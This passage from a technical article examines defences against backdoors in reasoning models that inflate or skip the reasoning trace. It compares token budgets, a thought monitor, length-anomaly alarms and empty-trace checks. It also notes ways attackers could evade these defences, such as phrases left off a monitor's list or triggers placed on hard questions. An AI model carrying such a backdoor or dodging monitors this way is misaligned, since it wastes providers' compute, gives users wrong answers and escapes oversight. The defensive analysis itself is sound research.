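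Chen and colleagues designed this for attackers who tamper with the web pages, documents and error messages that an agent reads, not for poisoned models. The limit should still hold against a backdoor, since it depends on the server's token counts and not on the agent's behavior. It would cap the bill, but a trigger that fired repeatedly could use up the allowance and leave the task unfinished.

Zhu and colleagues' Monitoring of Thought is more selective than a cap. It has GPT-4o-mini check the trace every 200 tokens and ends the trace if the reasoning is already sufficient, circular or too detailed for the question. On AIME 2024, it cut the token counts of four R1 models without a backdoor by 55% to 69%, slightly less than on MATH-500, and accuracy rose. The cost per AIME problem, including the monitor's fees, fell by 41% to 57%.

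No one appears to have tried the tool on a poisoned model, and the results would probably depend on the attack. BadReasoner's extra checks come after a complete solution, which is where the monitor is supposed to stop the model. With two "TODO"s, DeepSeek-R1-7B wrote 859 tokens on MATH-500, and a monitor that stopped it at the second check would save about half of them. Stopping there might lower the score, because the extra checks seem to have corrected many wrong answers.

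BadThink is harder to stop, because the monitor's instructions don't mention text unrelated to the question, so GPT-4o-mini might not cut the passage off. If it ended the trace early, the model would lose its real reasoning, as it would under a budget. The damage might be limited, because the R1 models in the AIME test wrote about 2,900 to 5,900 tokens after the monitor closed their traces, and probably did much of their working there.

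A monitor that fails to stop the padding makes the attack more expensive. It rereads the whole trace at every check, so its cost grows with the square of the length. For a trace of 10,000 tokens, 50 checks would read

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 255,000 tokens

At the prices Zhu and colleagues used, that costs about 10 cents, while the trace itself costs about 2 cents. They also tried a cheaper rule that ends the trace after too many phrases such as "but wait" or "another approach". It worked well on the smallest R1 model, but an attacker could avoid it by using phrases that aren't on its list, such as BadReasoner's "Let's double-check" and "To be more thorough".

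### Watching the length of traces

A provider can also look for traces that are much longer than the question needs. The original DeepSeek-R1-7B averages about 3,300 tokens on MATH-500 problems and 12,000 on AIME problems. If a trigger adds 10,000 tokens, as BadThink's does, a MATH-500 response would have about 13,300 tokens, close to the length of an ordinary AIME response. A single limit for all questions would then either miss the attack or flag many legitimate requests.

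A better detector would estimate the difficulty of each question and raise an alarm when the response is more than twice the expected length. The triggered MATH-500 response is four times as long as expected and would set off the alarm. A triggered AIME response would have about 22,000 tokens, only 1.8 times the expected number, so it would not. An attacker who knew about the alarm could therefore attach the trigger to hard questions.

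Sheng and colleagues' formula, which predicts the length of a trace before the trace starts, could supply the estimate. The provider would have to run the formula on a different, trusted model, because the trigger might change the prediction on the backdoored model.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose the service gets 100,000 requests a day, the alarm catches 95% of triggered requests, and 5% of ordinary responses also exceed twice the expected length. These rates are invented and fairly optimistic, since a request's difficulty is hard to judge in advance.

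| Share of requests with the trigger | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

If 1% of requests contained the trigger, five out of six alarms would be false, so the provider couldn't reasonably block a request or a customer because of one alarm. The alarms would be much more useful together. Of the 5,900 requests that set off the alarm, 950 (16%) would contain the trigger. Of the 94,100 others, only 50 (0.05%) would. A program that compared the phrases in the two groups would find that the trigger was about 300 times as common in the first, and the ratio would be just as large if only 0.1% of requests contained the trigger.

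A backdoor's trigger is fixed when the model is trained, whereas an attacker who uses a prompt can rewrite it for every request. Once the provider has found the trigger phrase, it can delete the phrase from every incoming question, and the attacker has to poison another model.

Length monitoring would miss a mild attack, such as two of BadReasoner's "TODO"s on a trace of normal length. Reading the traces may not help much with BadThink either. In a very small test, Liu and colleagues found that a classifier based on writing style did poorly on their refined passage.

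### When an empty trace is normal

An empty trace is a strong warning sign in a model that otherwise always thinks. Five of the eight backdoored models in the later BoT experiments kept their thinking on every ordinary question in both problem sets, so an empty trace from one of them would almost certainly mean that the trigger was present. The smallest R1 model, however, skipped its thinking on 3.2% of ordinary MATH-500 questions. At that rate, if 1% of requests contained the trigger, only about a quarter of this model's empty traces would come from the attack.

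An empty reasoning trace is a much weaker sign of an attack in services that skip thinking on purpose. Models such as Qwen3 let the user turn thinking off, and Monitoring of Thought inserts an empty thinking block for questions it classifies as easy. If a service answered 30% of ordinary questions without thinking and 1% of requests contained the trigger, about 3% of the empty traces would come from the attack.

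The provider can recover most of the signal by recording what turned the thinking off. The server can log both user settings and monitor decisions, so the provider can set those requests aside and investigate the rest. This doesn't work if the model decides when to think, because a triggered skip would look like any other decision. The provider would then have to look for empty traces on questions that seem hard, which brings back the problem of estimating difficulty.

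### Different defences for skipping and inflation

A backdoor that lengthens reasoning costs the provider money, but a budget on reasoning length limits the loss immediately, even if the provider has not identified the cause. Length monitoring can find the trigger later, after some wasted computation but usually few wrong answers. Monitoring of Thought looks best suited to padding that comes after the solution, as in BadReasoner. Screening for duplicated text suits BadThink if the developer has the training data.

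A token budget doesn't help against a backdoor that makes the model skip its reasoning, because the triggered response is already short. The harm is a wrong answer that somebody may act on, so the provider has to catch it before sending the response. If the model normally always thinks, the server can check for an empty trace as soon as the model closes it, when almost no computation has been wasted. The server could then restart the generation and block the closing delimiter for the first few hundred tokens.

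Forcing the trace to start with its usual first token might restore normal reasoning, since BoT seems to work mainly by changing that token. The model might instead write its short answer inside the trace. Testing this would require only a backdoored model and a small change to the server's software, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

Customers who can't see the reasoning trace can still check the number of reasoning tokens on their bill, if the provider reports it. If a hard question used none, it is worth asking again in different words, without any stock phrase at the end.
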